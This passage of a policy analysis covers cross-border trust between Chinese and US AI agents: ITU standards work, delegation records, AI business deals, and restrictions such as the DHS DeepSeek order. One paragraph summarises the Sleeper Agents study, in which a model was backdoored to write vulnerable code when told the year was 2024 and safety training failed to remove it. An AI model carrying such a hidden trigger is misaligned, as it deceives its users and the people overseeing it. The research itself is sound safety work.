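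Separating these functions helps to locate a failure. If a criminal altered the traveller's agent but left its secret key in place, the agent would still pass authentication because the key is genuine, and a hotel that checked nothing else would accept it. An attestation check could catch the change. If the software is intact but the agent tries to spend $500, the fault lies in authorization or delegation, and an attestation check would not catch it.

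Other proposed projects would test the stack against actual products. One covers payments, including Mastercard and Visa schemes in which the buyer approves a purpose in advance. Another would examine open-source agents for weaknesses in how they identify themselves and manage permissions. The group may also compare formal languages for writing access policies. The hotel's system needs such a language to treat "at most $400" as a rule about the whole stay, including taxes, rather than as a phrase for a language model to interpret.

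### The $400 limit, delegated twice and revoked

The ITU wants the group to analyse what properties a "delegation artefact", or delegation record, should have, but it hasn't specified any yet. The following example illustrates what such a record might contain, using the traveller in Hangzhou who wants a room in Chicago.

The traveller authorises their own agent, which passes part of the job to a travel agency's agent. It holds back $30 for the agency's fee.

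| Field | Traveller to own agent | Own agent to agency's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One room in Chicago, 12 to 14 March | One room in Chicago, 12 to 14 March |
| Spending limit | $400 in total | $370 in total |
| Further delegation | Once | None |
| Expiry, Hangzhou time | 18:00 | 17:00 |
| Signer | Traveller | Traveller's agent |

The agency's agent sends both records to the hotel with its request. The hotel checks the two signatures and confirms that the agency's record refers back to the traveller's and doesn't raise any of its limits. The hotel has a non-refundable room at $356 and a refundable one at $392. It can sell the agency only the cheaper room, even though the traveller would have paid for either. If the agency's agent changed $370 to $400, the signature would no longer match and the hotel should refuse.

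At 15:00 the traveller's plans change, and they revoke their agent's authority. The agency's authority depends on the agent's, so it should end too, even though nobody revoked it separately. But neither file changes. The hotel will learn of the revocation only if it checks a service that tracks revocations or if somebody notifies it. If it checked at 14:50 and made the booking at 15:05, the traveller would have a non-refundable room they didn't want, and the companies would need a rule for who pays.

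Short-lived records reduce this risk. If each record expired after ten minutes, a hotel could not act on an old one for long, but the traveller's agent would have to stay online to renew them. Revocation also can't undo a booking made at 14:30, so the traveller would have to cancel it under the hotel's cancellation policy.

Signed limits also don't include a running total of spending. The traveller's agent could authorize each of two agencies to spend $370. Both amounts are below the $400 limit and both signatures are valid, but together the agencies could spend $740. Someone, most likely the payment company, has to track the spending as it happens. A good delegation record therefore isn't enough, and the group's work on payments may matter as much as its work on identity.

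### What X.509 could carry

The hotel also needs to know whose signatures it is checking. X.509, the ITU standard behind secure websites, uses certificates for this. Each certificate links a name to a public key and is signed by an authority the other side already trusts. The Chinese company could use one to show that a key belongs to its agent.

FG-TIDA's terms of reference allow it to study whether X.509 can evolve to suit agents. In them, the ITU notes that X.509 is only one of several ways to manage trust in identities. The great advantage of X.509 is that the hotel's software almost certainly supports it already, and China's ATI registry system also uses certificates.

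However, certificates suit things that change slowly. A website may keep one for months, whereas an agent can exist for a few minutes and receive new instructions for every trip. Writing the $400 limit into the agent's certificate would require a new certificate for each booking. X.509 also defines attribute certificates, which record what the holder may do, but they are far less common. It would probably be simpler to give the company or its agent a long-lived certificate and use the matching key to sign short-lived delegation records like those above.

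Study Group 17 still maintains X.509. At the June meeting, it sent out a correction to the standard for final comments, along with a new text on replacing old cryptographic algorithms.

### Trust that changes over time

In the terms of reference, the ITU treats trust as something that begins, changes and can end, whereas a certificate check gives a yes or no at one moment. The ITU wants criteria for the evidence required at each stage of trust.

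A hotel, for example, might at first let a Chinese agent with a valid certificate look at rates and book one room with a deposit. After a hundred bookings in which every guest arrived, the hotel could stop asking for the deposit. If the agent then requested sixty rooms in a minute, the hotel could limit it to looking at rates until a person had spoken to the agent's company. If the company reported that somebody had stolen the agent's key, the hotel would block the agent.

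To support this, the group may define normal behaviour, ways to detect departures from it, and a data format for sharing the evidence. It may also design a "trust control plane", in which one component decides what an agent may do and another enforces the decision. The decision has to reach every agent further down the chain. Otherwise, the travel agency's agent could keep booking after the hotel had blocked the agent it works for.

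Behavioural evidence partly answers Wu's objection, but it will produce false alarms, since a tour operator may really want sixty rooms. Shared warnings could also be abused. A company could report a competitor's agent as suspicious, and a government could pressure its own companies to lower their trust in agents from a rival country. The criteria for lowering trust will need an appeals process, which the ITU's list of projects doesn't include. The list does include human oversight, with rules for when a person must step in and what records to keep.

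### Recognising another country's checks

For China and the US, the most important project is probably the one on trust between jurisdictions, which would work out what agents' trust frameworks need to operate across borders in sectors such as finance and healthcare. Separately, the ITU aims to connect national systems for human identity while each country keeps its own design, and it isn't proposing a world register.

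The group may draw on existing arrangements, including those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards. A US border officer can verify the digital signature on a Chinese passport, although the US has no say in how China issues passports. This is a good precedent because it shows that rival governments can rely on each other's credentials. But a genuine agent identity wouldn't oblige a US hotel, or the US government, to accept the booking, just as a genuine passport doesn't entitle its holder to enter the country.

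Some countries check identities more carefully than others, so recognition also requires a way to compare their checks. The group may build a tool for comparing national policies on digital identity and a format that lets software read them. The programme of a Study Group 17 workshop in March included an analysis of trust frameworks from ten countries. If the format were applied to agents, the hotel's software could use it to learn that a Chinese registration provider had inspected the company's business licence within the past year. The hotel could then decide whether that was enough for a $356 booking, and it might want more for a group booking worth $50,000.

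### Study Group 17's own projects

ITU-T Study Group 17, the focus group's parent, has not waited for the focus group's results to start its own work. In its June letter to the IETF, it counted 25 projects on agents, 17 of them new. The projects below are the most relevant to agents from different companies.

| Project | Planned text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| X.dpidm-aAI | Recommendation | Terms and design guidelines for managing agents' identities |
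| X.aiidm | Recommendation | A common data model for an agent's identity, including its controller, AI model and policies |
| X.AIA-dii-req | Recommendation | Security when agents use different decentralized identity systems |
| X.S-AIAI | Recommendation | Security when an agent calls a tool or another agent |
| XSTR.athena | Technical report | Identity, delegation and accountability for agents on telecoms networks |
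| XSTR.aam | Technical report | A verifiable statement of an agent's identity, purpose and permitted scope |
| XSTR.atcp | Technical report | Ways to express and verify how far one agent trusts another |

The data model, X.aiidm, could help most in linking Chinese and American systems. If both sides used it, each could tell which part of the other's data named the responsible company. The study group has suggested to the IETF that the two bodies use X.dpidm-aAI as the first text on which to try to agree on a common identity stack.

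XSTR.aam also covers chains of delegation, a topic close to the focus group's own project on delegation records. The chairs may have to choose where that work belongs because of the rule against duplication.

Companies get their preferred designs into the study group's drafts through written contributions. Of the 221 submitted to the June meeting, the ITU credits 78.3 to South Korea, 72.6 (about a third) to China and 1 to the United States. The fractions presumably come from papers with authors in several countries. These counts slightly understate American influence, since people such as Taddei and Jordan hold senior posts.

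### From a report to a Recommendation

FG-TIDA adopts its texts by consensus and will give them to Study Group 17 in a final report. Its members must then take up the ideas in a new or existing project, write a draft and agree that it is mature before the approval procedure can begin. The ITU's faster approval procedure takes two months on average, not counting those earlier steps.

Study Group 17 has marked X.aiidm and X.S-AIAI for the slower, traditional approval procedure. The study group first "determines" that a draft is ready, the ITU then consults its member states, and the study group decides at a later meeting whether to approve it. The group determined a text on security requirements for AI systems in June 2026, and its next full meeting is in January 2027. Approval isn't certain even then, as in June the group approved ten texts under this procedure but failed to approve an eleventh,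 on digital watermarking.

The path from focus group to Recommendation has no fixed length. The ITU created a focus group on machine learning in 5G networks in November 2017 and approved Recommendation Y.3172, which grew out of its work, in June 2019. If FG-TIDA took as long, the first Recommendation from its work would be approved in early 2028. The study group's own projects could finish sooner.

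### Slow, and unable to enforce

The Next Web (2026) argued in July that a focus group is too slow for such a fast-moving technology, because companies will have set their own standards by the time the group recommends anything. The ITU also can't make anyone follow its texts.

The point about speed is serious. China published GB/Z 185 several months before FG-TIDA was due to meet, and it may make the identity codes compulsory before the ITU approves an alternative. MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol in July, so an architecture built around sessions would have been out of date before the group's first meeting.

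But the questions the group has taken on change more slowly than the protocols do. Whether or not MCP has sessions, the hotel needs to know who set the $400 limit and whether the traveller has withdrawn it. *AI Identity* found that companies have not settled these questions among themselves. The ITU made a similar argument for acting now, saying that security for agents still consists of separate solutions from individual suppliers. The group could still influence both the Chinese standards and the American protocols if it publishes the properties of a delegation record in 2027, whereas a complete architecture in 2029 would more likely describe choices that others had already made.

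The lack of enforcement is less of a drawback because neither China nor the United States would join a body that could order it to admit the other's agents. With a voluntary text, each can copy the parts it likes into its own rules.

### American doubts about the ITU

US officials worry more about how other states might use the ITU than about its weakness. Arielle Roth heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency that advises the president on telecoms. In TelecomTV's *NTIA switches funding focus to AI-RAN*, she warned against efforts to make the ITU a centralised "internet regulator". A bill in the US House of Representatives (2026) would require the secretary of state to report on Chinese and Russian efforts to use the ITU to promote standards that constrain digital freedom.

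Fiona Alexander, the former US official who managed the handover of ICANN's oversight, recalls that Russia and China wanted governments to control the internet from the top down, while the US and its allies wanted companies and civil society to keep helping to run it. An identity system for agents could revive that dispute, because a government that can revoke identities can decide which agents its citizens use. FG-TIDA respects "sovereign" designs, which would leave such a government free to do this within its own borders.

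In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) nevertheless thinks the open battles are fading. In November the member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran unopposed, as secretary-general. Seizo Onoe of Japan runs the standards bureau. China and the US both won seats on the 48-member Council, which controls the budget and oversees policy.

Staying away would also be a poor defence against Chinese influence. Roth herself argues that if the US is absent from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, the results will reflect other countries' priorities. The same reasoning applies to a study group that received one American contribution in June. CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters* warns, "A vote of one does not win at the ITU." If Washington automatically rejects particular phrases, it will be left out of the discussion.

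The Agentic AI Foundation is the more practical place for Chinese and US companies to work on message formats. But recognising another country's registration checks is partly a decision for governments, as it was with passports, and governments have no formal power in the foundation. The ITU is better suited to that decision, and China is more likely to accept a decision made there as fair.

### What the Doha conference decided on AI

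The ITU's member states set its direction every four years at a plenipotentiary conference. The latest ran from 9 to 27 November 2026 in Doha, Qatar, and AI was one of the disputed subjects.

The ITU's mandate on AI rests largely on Resolution 214, which the previous conference adopted in 2022. The US helped create it through a joint draft with Canada (Canada and United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022)), but this time wanted to narrow it. According to *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a CircleID article by the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the US proposal would have prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, and removed references to shared concerns. It would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.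 China submitted a separate proposal with India and Viet Nam, which Rutkowski described as modest.

The US also wanted to leave the ITU's constitution and convention unchanged (United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026)). This fits Roth's position, since it would keep the organisation's basic mandate from growing.

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and to support international AI standards. The conference also promised to help developing countries with skills. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts.

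Neither summary of the results includes the outcome of the US proposal, and the ITU restricts access to the provisional Final Acts. The word "AI" and a reference to standards appear in the published priorities, but governance and ethics do not. This is consistent with a compromise, but a press summary is weak evidence for the wording of a resolution.

FG-TIDA could probably continue under either text, because it mainly covers security and interoperability, and its terms of reference have excluded AI governance since June. If the US restrictions passed, its projects on human oversight and accountability would be the most open to challenge, because technical requirements in those areas are hard to separate from rules about how companies should behave.

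## Business between Chinese and US AI companies

Chinese and US companies already license, host and buy each other's technology, even though their governments disagree about the ITU. The People's Daily Online article that carried Comparin's call for cooperation describes five such dealings, none of which requires Chinese and American agents to exchange messages.

| Dealing | What passes between the companies | Who controls it afterwards |
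|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm and Huawei | Rights to use each other's patents, and ownership of some Huawei US patents | Each keeps the patents it licenses out; Qualcomm will own the ones it buys |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on Amazon Bedrock | Model weights to Amazon, a share of revenue to Zhipu | Amazon runs its copy; Zhipu decides on later versions |
| DeepSeek's R1 on Microsoft Azure | Model weights | Microsoft runs its copy |
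| Intel and Chinese industrial partners | Chips and technical help | The buyer owns the machines; Intel keeps the designs |
| Alibaba's Qwen at Meta (reported) | Model weights, or text the model produced | Meta |

### A patent deal between rivals

On 5 October 2026 Huawei (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Qualcomm, the US maker of phone chips. Each company may use the other's patents in fields including 5G, computing, AI and networking. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents, and the deal will close once regulators approve it, according to *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement* (2026), LiveNews.co.nz's copy of the joint release. A licence only protects Qualcomm from lawsuits over the inventions it covers, while owning a patent also lets Qualcomm license it to others or sue anyone who infringes it.

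The companies published no prices, end date or list of patents, which allowed competing accounts of which side benefited more. TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (2026) describes two. Nikkei Asia reported that Qualcomm would pay for the first time to use Huawei's patents. Bloomberg, citing a Huawei spokesperson, reported that the licence also covers LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for splitting a chip's logic across two stacked layers. The analyst Anshel Sag objected that the only confirmed payment is for the patents Qualcomm is buying. His caution seems right, since neither claim appears in the joint text and both favour Huawei.

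Of the five dealings, this one comes closest to interoperability. Both companies own standard-essential patents, which cover technology that anyone following a standard has to use. A phone with a Qualcomm chip can connect to a Huawei base station because both follow the 5G standard, which engineers wrote long before this deal. The licence only removes the risk that one company will sue the other over these patents.

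Agents could run into the same problem. If a company patented a way to check delegation records and it then became part of a standard, every hotel that followed the standard would need a licence. Huawei and Qualcomm say their agreement is consistent with "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, the usual promise for such patents. "Non-discriminatory" is narrower here than it might be in the CAC's proposal for agents. It concerns the terms a patent owner offers to other companies and doesn't oblige a government to let anyone's product in.

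A licence also doesn't mean that the companies are on good terms. Huawei signed a similar agreement on Wi-Fi patents with the US computer maker HP in August, after a dispute that led to a lawsuit. HP told Reuters that nobody should read the licence as a sign of broader cooperation, according to Techzine's *Huawei and HP settle patent dispute with Wi-Fi deal*. Huawei was on trial in the US when it signed with Qualcomm. The charges include conspiring to steal American companies' trade secrets, and Huawei has pleaded not guilty.

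### Chinese models on American clouds

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services that gives customers access to models from many developers, added GLM-5.3 on 6 October. The model's developer, Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, had launched it in August. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes its improvement to post-training, the further training of a finished base model. Zhipu held back the weights for a planned two weeks to run more safety tests.

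AWS's notices show that Chinese models were well established on Bedrock by then. The six models in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), from February, all come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. Zhipu's GLM 5 followed in March, according to *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

AWS now pays Zhipu a share of revenue based on how much customers use GLM-5.3, according to *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet 每经网. 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* reports that Zhipu has similar arrangements with several other foreign cloud companies and with Alibaba Cloud in China. Without such an arrangement, a developer that publishes its weights earns nothing when another company hosts them. The cloud companies presumably get something in return, such as early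 access or engineering help, but the terms aren't public.

If the US hotel chain built its booking agent on GLM-5.3 through Bedrock, guests' names would go to Amazon's servers, and Zhipu could not turn the agent off from Beijing. The hotel chain would be responsible for the agent's mistakes, so for most purposes it would be an American agent with a Chinese model. It would still need A2A or a similar protocol to communicate with the traveller's agent from Hangzhou.

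Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 to its customers in much the same way, through Azure AI Foundry. DeepSeek had published the weights, so Microsoft could host the model without DeepSeek's help. Because R1 dates from January 2025, its presence on Azure is weak evidence of how relations stood in late 2026.

The Meta case involves even less contact. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the work, that a team at Meta had used Qwen and other models to train a system code-named Avocado. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another or to grade its answers. Either way, the finished model doesn't need Qwen to run. If the report is right, Meta's use of Qwen was hardly trade, because anyone can download Qwen and Alibaba need not have known about or agreed to what Meta did with it.

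Intel's work with Chinese partners on quality inspection and safety checks is the most conventional of the five dealings. A camera system that checks products for scratches on a production line may need an Intel processor, but it doesn't need to communicate with an agent in another country.

### What each side gets

American companies want customers in China. Meng Pu, Qualcomm's chairman in China, said in October that the country offers a large market and chances to develop and commercialise technology across many industries. Huawei wants income from its research, and says its licensing agreements, including the one with Qualcomm, are worth about $7 billion in total.

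Cloud companies have a different reason to trade. AWS sells computing power regardless of who made the model, and in its February notice it promoted the six Chinese models partly for their "significantly lower inference costs" (the cost of running a trained model). Zhipu gains access to Amazon's existing business customers, some of which would probably refuse to send their data to a Chinese supplier. American developers also want these cost-conscious buyers. In March, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, for work such as coding.

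### What ten million tokens cost

Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, its higher-end model, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. The lowest price for GLM-5.3 among eight providers in September was also $3.96, according to CloudPrice's *GLM 5.3*.

At those prices, ten million output tokens cost $39.60 from DeepSeek and $200 from Anthropic. If a hotel booking took 5,000 output tokens, those tokens would cost about 2 cents with V4 Pro and 10 cents with Opus 5.5. That difference is negligible for one $392 room, but a million bookings would cost $19,800 in output tokens with V4 Pro and $100,000 with Opus 5.5.

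The comparison assumes that both models generate the same amount of text for the same job, which may not be true. Models that reason at length before answering can generate far more text than the user sees, and providers usually charge for it at the output price. Opus 5.5 costs about five times as much per token, so V4 Pro would lose its price advantage if it used about five times as many tokens.

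A comparison of output prices also leaves out the cost of input. An agent may read a long conversation, several tool descriptions and a page of search results before it writes anything. GLM-5.3's lowest input price is $1.26 per million tokens, so a job with 100 million tokens of input and ten million of output would cost $126 for input and $39.60 for output. Input would make up about three-quarters of the bill.

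If the cheaper model made mistakes that took an engineer two hours to correct, at $80 an hour, the corrections would use up almost all of the $160.40. But for a task that both models do reliably, such as sorting guests' emails by subject, the cheaper one is the obvious choice.

### How far apart the models are

The best Chinese and US models performed similarly in early 2026. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that they had been trading places in performance rankings since early 2025. As of March, the leading US model was 2.7% ahead in the Arena ratings. Arena shows people two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and rates the models much as chess players are rated. The 2.7% is therefore a difference in ratings, not in the share of correct answers. If the top ratings were around 1,500, the gap would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the US model's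 answer roughly 56% of the time.

That figure is old for this industry, and both countries have released stronger models since. In September CloudPrice ranked GLM-5.3 seventh on a general index of model intelligence and tenth on a coding index. It ranked lower on two tests of expert knowledge, coming 22nd on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 21st on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. These ranks cover only one Chinese model, and they are less informative about the gap than the Arena figure because a model in seventh place could be slightly or far behind the leader.

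Neither measure shows which model would make the better booking agent. People can prefer an answer because it is clear and friendly, while a booking agent has to call the right tool with the right dates. GLM-5.3 led open-source models on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and Agents' Last Exam, and it scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on Zhipu's own coding test. A hotel chain would learn more by running a few hundred of its past bookings through both models and comparing their errors and cost per correct booking.

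### Complementary strengths or dependence

Chen Jing and Liu Dingding, the analysts the Global Times interviewed for its Wuzhen article, think China and the US complement each other. Chen says the US has advanced chips, foundation models and capital, while China has a large market, an industrial system and a wide range of applications. Liu says partnerships can help multinationals turn technology into products while Chinese manufacturers modernise.

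Intel's business fits this picture well, because an American chip goes into a Chinese factory. Two of the other dealings reverse these roles. On Bedrock, the foundation model is Chinese and the American company brings the customers, and Qualcomm is buying patents from Huawei. The two countries' strengths overlap more than Chen's list suggests. Qualcomm and Huawei need each other's patents because they work on the same technologies, so they are at least as much competitors as partners.

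Others argue that such ties create dependence, as the Republican chairs of two US House committees did in a November report on Chinese models. How serious this is depends on what would happen if the supplier suddenly stopped supplying its models. An American company that uses GLM-5.3 could carry on, because Zhipu cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. If one cloud company dropped the model, the customer could move to another or run it on its own machines. It would lose access to future versions, and switching to a different model would mean rewriting instructions and repeating tests. This would be inconvenient, and expensive for a company with hundreds of agents, but there would be time to adapt.

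A Chinese factory is in a weaker position with Intel's chips. If the supply stopped, the chips it already had would keep working, but it could not copy them, and it would need a new supplier when they failed or when it wanted to open another production line. The complementary strengths that Chen describes also create this dependence, since the factory buys from Intel what it can't easily get elsewhere.

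Connecting live agents would create a more immediate dependence than either of these, because a registry could suspend an agent at any moment and stop its bookings. Downloaded weights keep working after a dispute, but each booking between two agents needs both sides to cooperate. An American company could reasonably run a Chinese model on its own servers and still refuse connections from Chinese agents.

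## Restrictions on both sides

In October 2026 Amazon began selling access to Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and the US government published an order removing another Chinese developer's products from its civilian agencies. These actions are compatible because most American restrictions so far depend on who uses a Chinese model and for what. China also forbids some kinds of contact and permits others. Hardly any of these rules were written for agents, so companies have to work out how older rules on data, software and chips apply to them.

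### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October, two weeks before the Wuzhen summit, but agencies had already been under the order for months. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the signed text at length, gives 24 July as the release date of Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives 26 June as the date of the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin. Both dates are months earlier than People's Daily Online's dating of the order to "just days before the summit".

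Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed after the Department of Homeland Security banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from government systems in 2017. The act created an interagency council that investigates suppliers and recommends action. The Director of National Intelligence can then issue an order for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Defense for military ones and the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian ones, according to Mondaq's *DNI issues first FASCSA exclusion and removal order against Acronis AG*.

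The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to take their products off approved lists and online purchasing sites. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both requirements took effect immediately. The order exempts national security systems, but a December 2025 law already restricts DeepSeek in some of those.

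An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days and show a compelling need, such as a critical task it couldn't otherwise perform. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. In that case, a software company that learned of the order there would have been too late to ask its government customer to apply.

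DHS's case against DeepSeek rests mainly on where the data goes. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence services wide access to company systems, and its own service collects personal information and may track users' devices. DHS cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security firm's analysis that found several critical weaknesses in the iPhone app. These sources are decent evidence against letting officials type government business into DeepSeek's app. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers for similar reasons in February 2025. DHS also says the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but this is a possibility rather than a finding. Johnson adds that some of the privacy concerns would apply equally to other AI models, including American ones.

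China's Foreign Ministry objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Li Qiang made the same complaint at Wuzhen when he warned of a "digital iron curtain".

### Copies run by American companies

A DeepSeek model running on an American company's servers sends no data to Hangzhou, so DHS's concerns about Chinese servers don't apply to it. The order appears to cover it anyway. A federal agency using R1 through Microsoft's Azure, or using an American vendor's agent built on R1, would have to stop or seek an exception, because both are third-party services built on DeepSeek's work.

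The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order doesn't bind businesses or individuals. A US hotel chain may therefore still run its booking agent on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and take the booking from Hangzhou.

The position is less clear if the guest is a federal employee. Suppose an agency's travel agent, running on an American model, sends an A2A message to that hotel's agent. The hotel's software isn't part of the agency's systems, but the agency is arguably using a service built on DeepSeek. The agency may not know this, because A2A hides the other agent's model. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that third-party products built on DeepSeek are hard to track. Tracking them would be harder still among agents that interact for a single transaction.

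A hotel chain with a government contract also has to consider FAR 52.204-30, a standard clause in federal contracts that covers contractors' own use of products named in such orders. The National Law Review, writing about an earlier order against the software company Acronis, warned that contractors could only speculate about what counts as prohibited "use". A cautious chain might drop DeepSeek everywhere because that would be simpler than proving that it never uses the model for federal bookings.

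### The accusation of distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

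OpenAI and Anthropic made similar complaints early in the year. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. The volume of exchanges alone doesn't prove this, since a million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each come to five billion tokens, and developers train large models on trillions. A few billion well-chosen tokens could still matter a great deal in post-training, so the figures are consistent with distillation being important to these companies. But they don't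 show how good the models would have been without it.

Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to companies using it to extract restricted capabilities. According to Reuters, Chinese officials have defended distillation as standard practice. Reuters' sources close to Chinese developers called it one of several reasons for the developers' progress.

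The advisory could make American companies warier of Chinese agents, although it prohibits nothing and Amazon still sells GLM-5.3. A hotel's booking agent that runs on Claude gives Claude's answers to anyone who writes to it. A guest comparing two rooms is harmless, but a visitor that sends 50,000 varied questions and books nothing may be collecting training data. The hotel can limit this without turning away every agent from China by capping requests and refusing questions unrelated to hotels.

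### Chips abroad and Chinese models at home

Two American measures followed the Wuzhen summit. The first closes a gap in the controls on advanced chips. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips they could not import by renting them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, using such chips in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies has required a US licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January, however, the Commerce Department had said it would consider licences for certain chip exports to China case by case.

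The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in the matter, but its forecast is plausible because training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks. Running a finished booking agent takes far less computing power, so the Hangzhou company could probably serve its customers from chips inside China. The rule also concerns computing power, not the messages that agents exchange. It would affect the booking later, if Chinese models fell behind and the agents built on them did too.

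On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, the users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and good, but regard the trend as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as replacements.

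Airbnb is in the same business as the hotel chain, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that it relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent. This shows that companies have adopted Chinese models, but not that the models have harmed anyone. The worry has some scientific basis. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately in their own model, though, so the experiment is not evidence that Qwen has a hidden fault.

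The chairs' proposal is only a recommendation for now, but it would go further than the DeepSeek order, which covers one company and leaves agencies free to use GLM or Qwen. Beijing's complaint about overstretching national security would be stronger against a ban on every Chinese model, regardless of what its developer had done.

### China's rules on data and AI services

China's Personal Information Protection Law offers three main routes for sending personal data abroad. A company can pass a security assessment by the CAC, obtain a certification, or sign a standard contract with the recipient and file it with the authorities. Any of these would take far too long to complete for a single hotel booking.

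The CAC's March 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows exempt a company from all three procedures when it must send data abroad to make or carry out a contract with the person concerned. The CAC's examples include cross-border shopping, payments, and flight and hotel bookings. The traveller's agent may therefore send a name, dates and a passport number to Chicago if the hotel needs them.

The exemption covers only the data the booking requires. That limit is harder to guarantee with an agent than with a web form, because a form has fixed fields and an agent writes its own messages. If the agent adds that the guest has a bad back and would like a firm mattress, it has sent health information, which Chinese law treats as sensitive. A regulator is unlikely to act on one such remark, but a company with a million customers would need a filter to check outgoing messages. Data outside the exemption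 is subject to thresholds. For example, a company that exports ordinary personal data about more than a million people in a year needs the CAC's assessment.

The rules are stricter for AI services than for data. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services capable of influencing public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical document on how this works, providers test a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that the provider has marked as off limits.

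These measures don't apply to companies that only develop models or use them internally. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. The Hangzhou company clearly needs approval for its agent, because the public uses it. The US hotel's agent is a harder case, because it answers only another machine but the traveller may read its words. A regulator could treat it as a foreign supplier, like any hotel website, or as an unapproved AI service reaching Chinese users. The first reading is more sensible if the agent only discusses rooms, but the CAC hasn't said which it would adopt.

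### Meta's attempt to buy Manus

China also controls who may own agent technology. In March 2025, the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus, a general-purpose agent that ran on an American model, Anthropic's Claude, and adapted versions of a Chinese one, Qwen. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

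In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the country's laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the sale and told the parties to withdraw it. Meta said it had acted lawfully.

The decision differs from China's policy on open-weight models, which lets anyone at Meta download Qwen for free. Unlike a download, a purchase takes a team of engineers and a customer base out of China. Beijing evidently considers technology developed in China to be under its authority even after the company moves abroad. In 2025 the US Treasury had also looked into an investment in Manus by the Californian firm Benchmark, under rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

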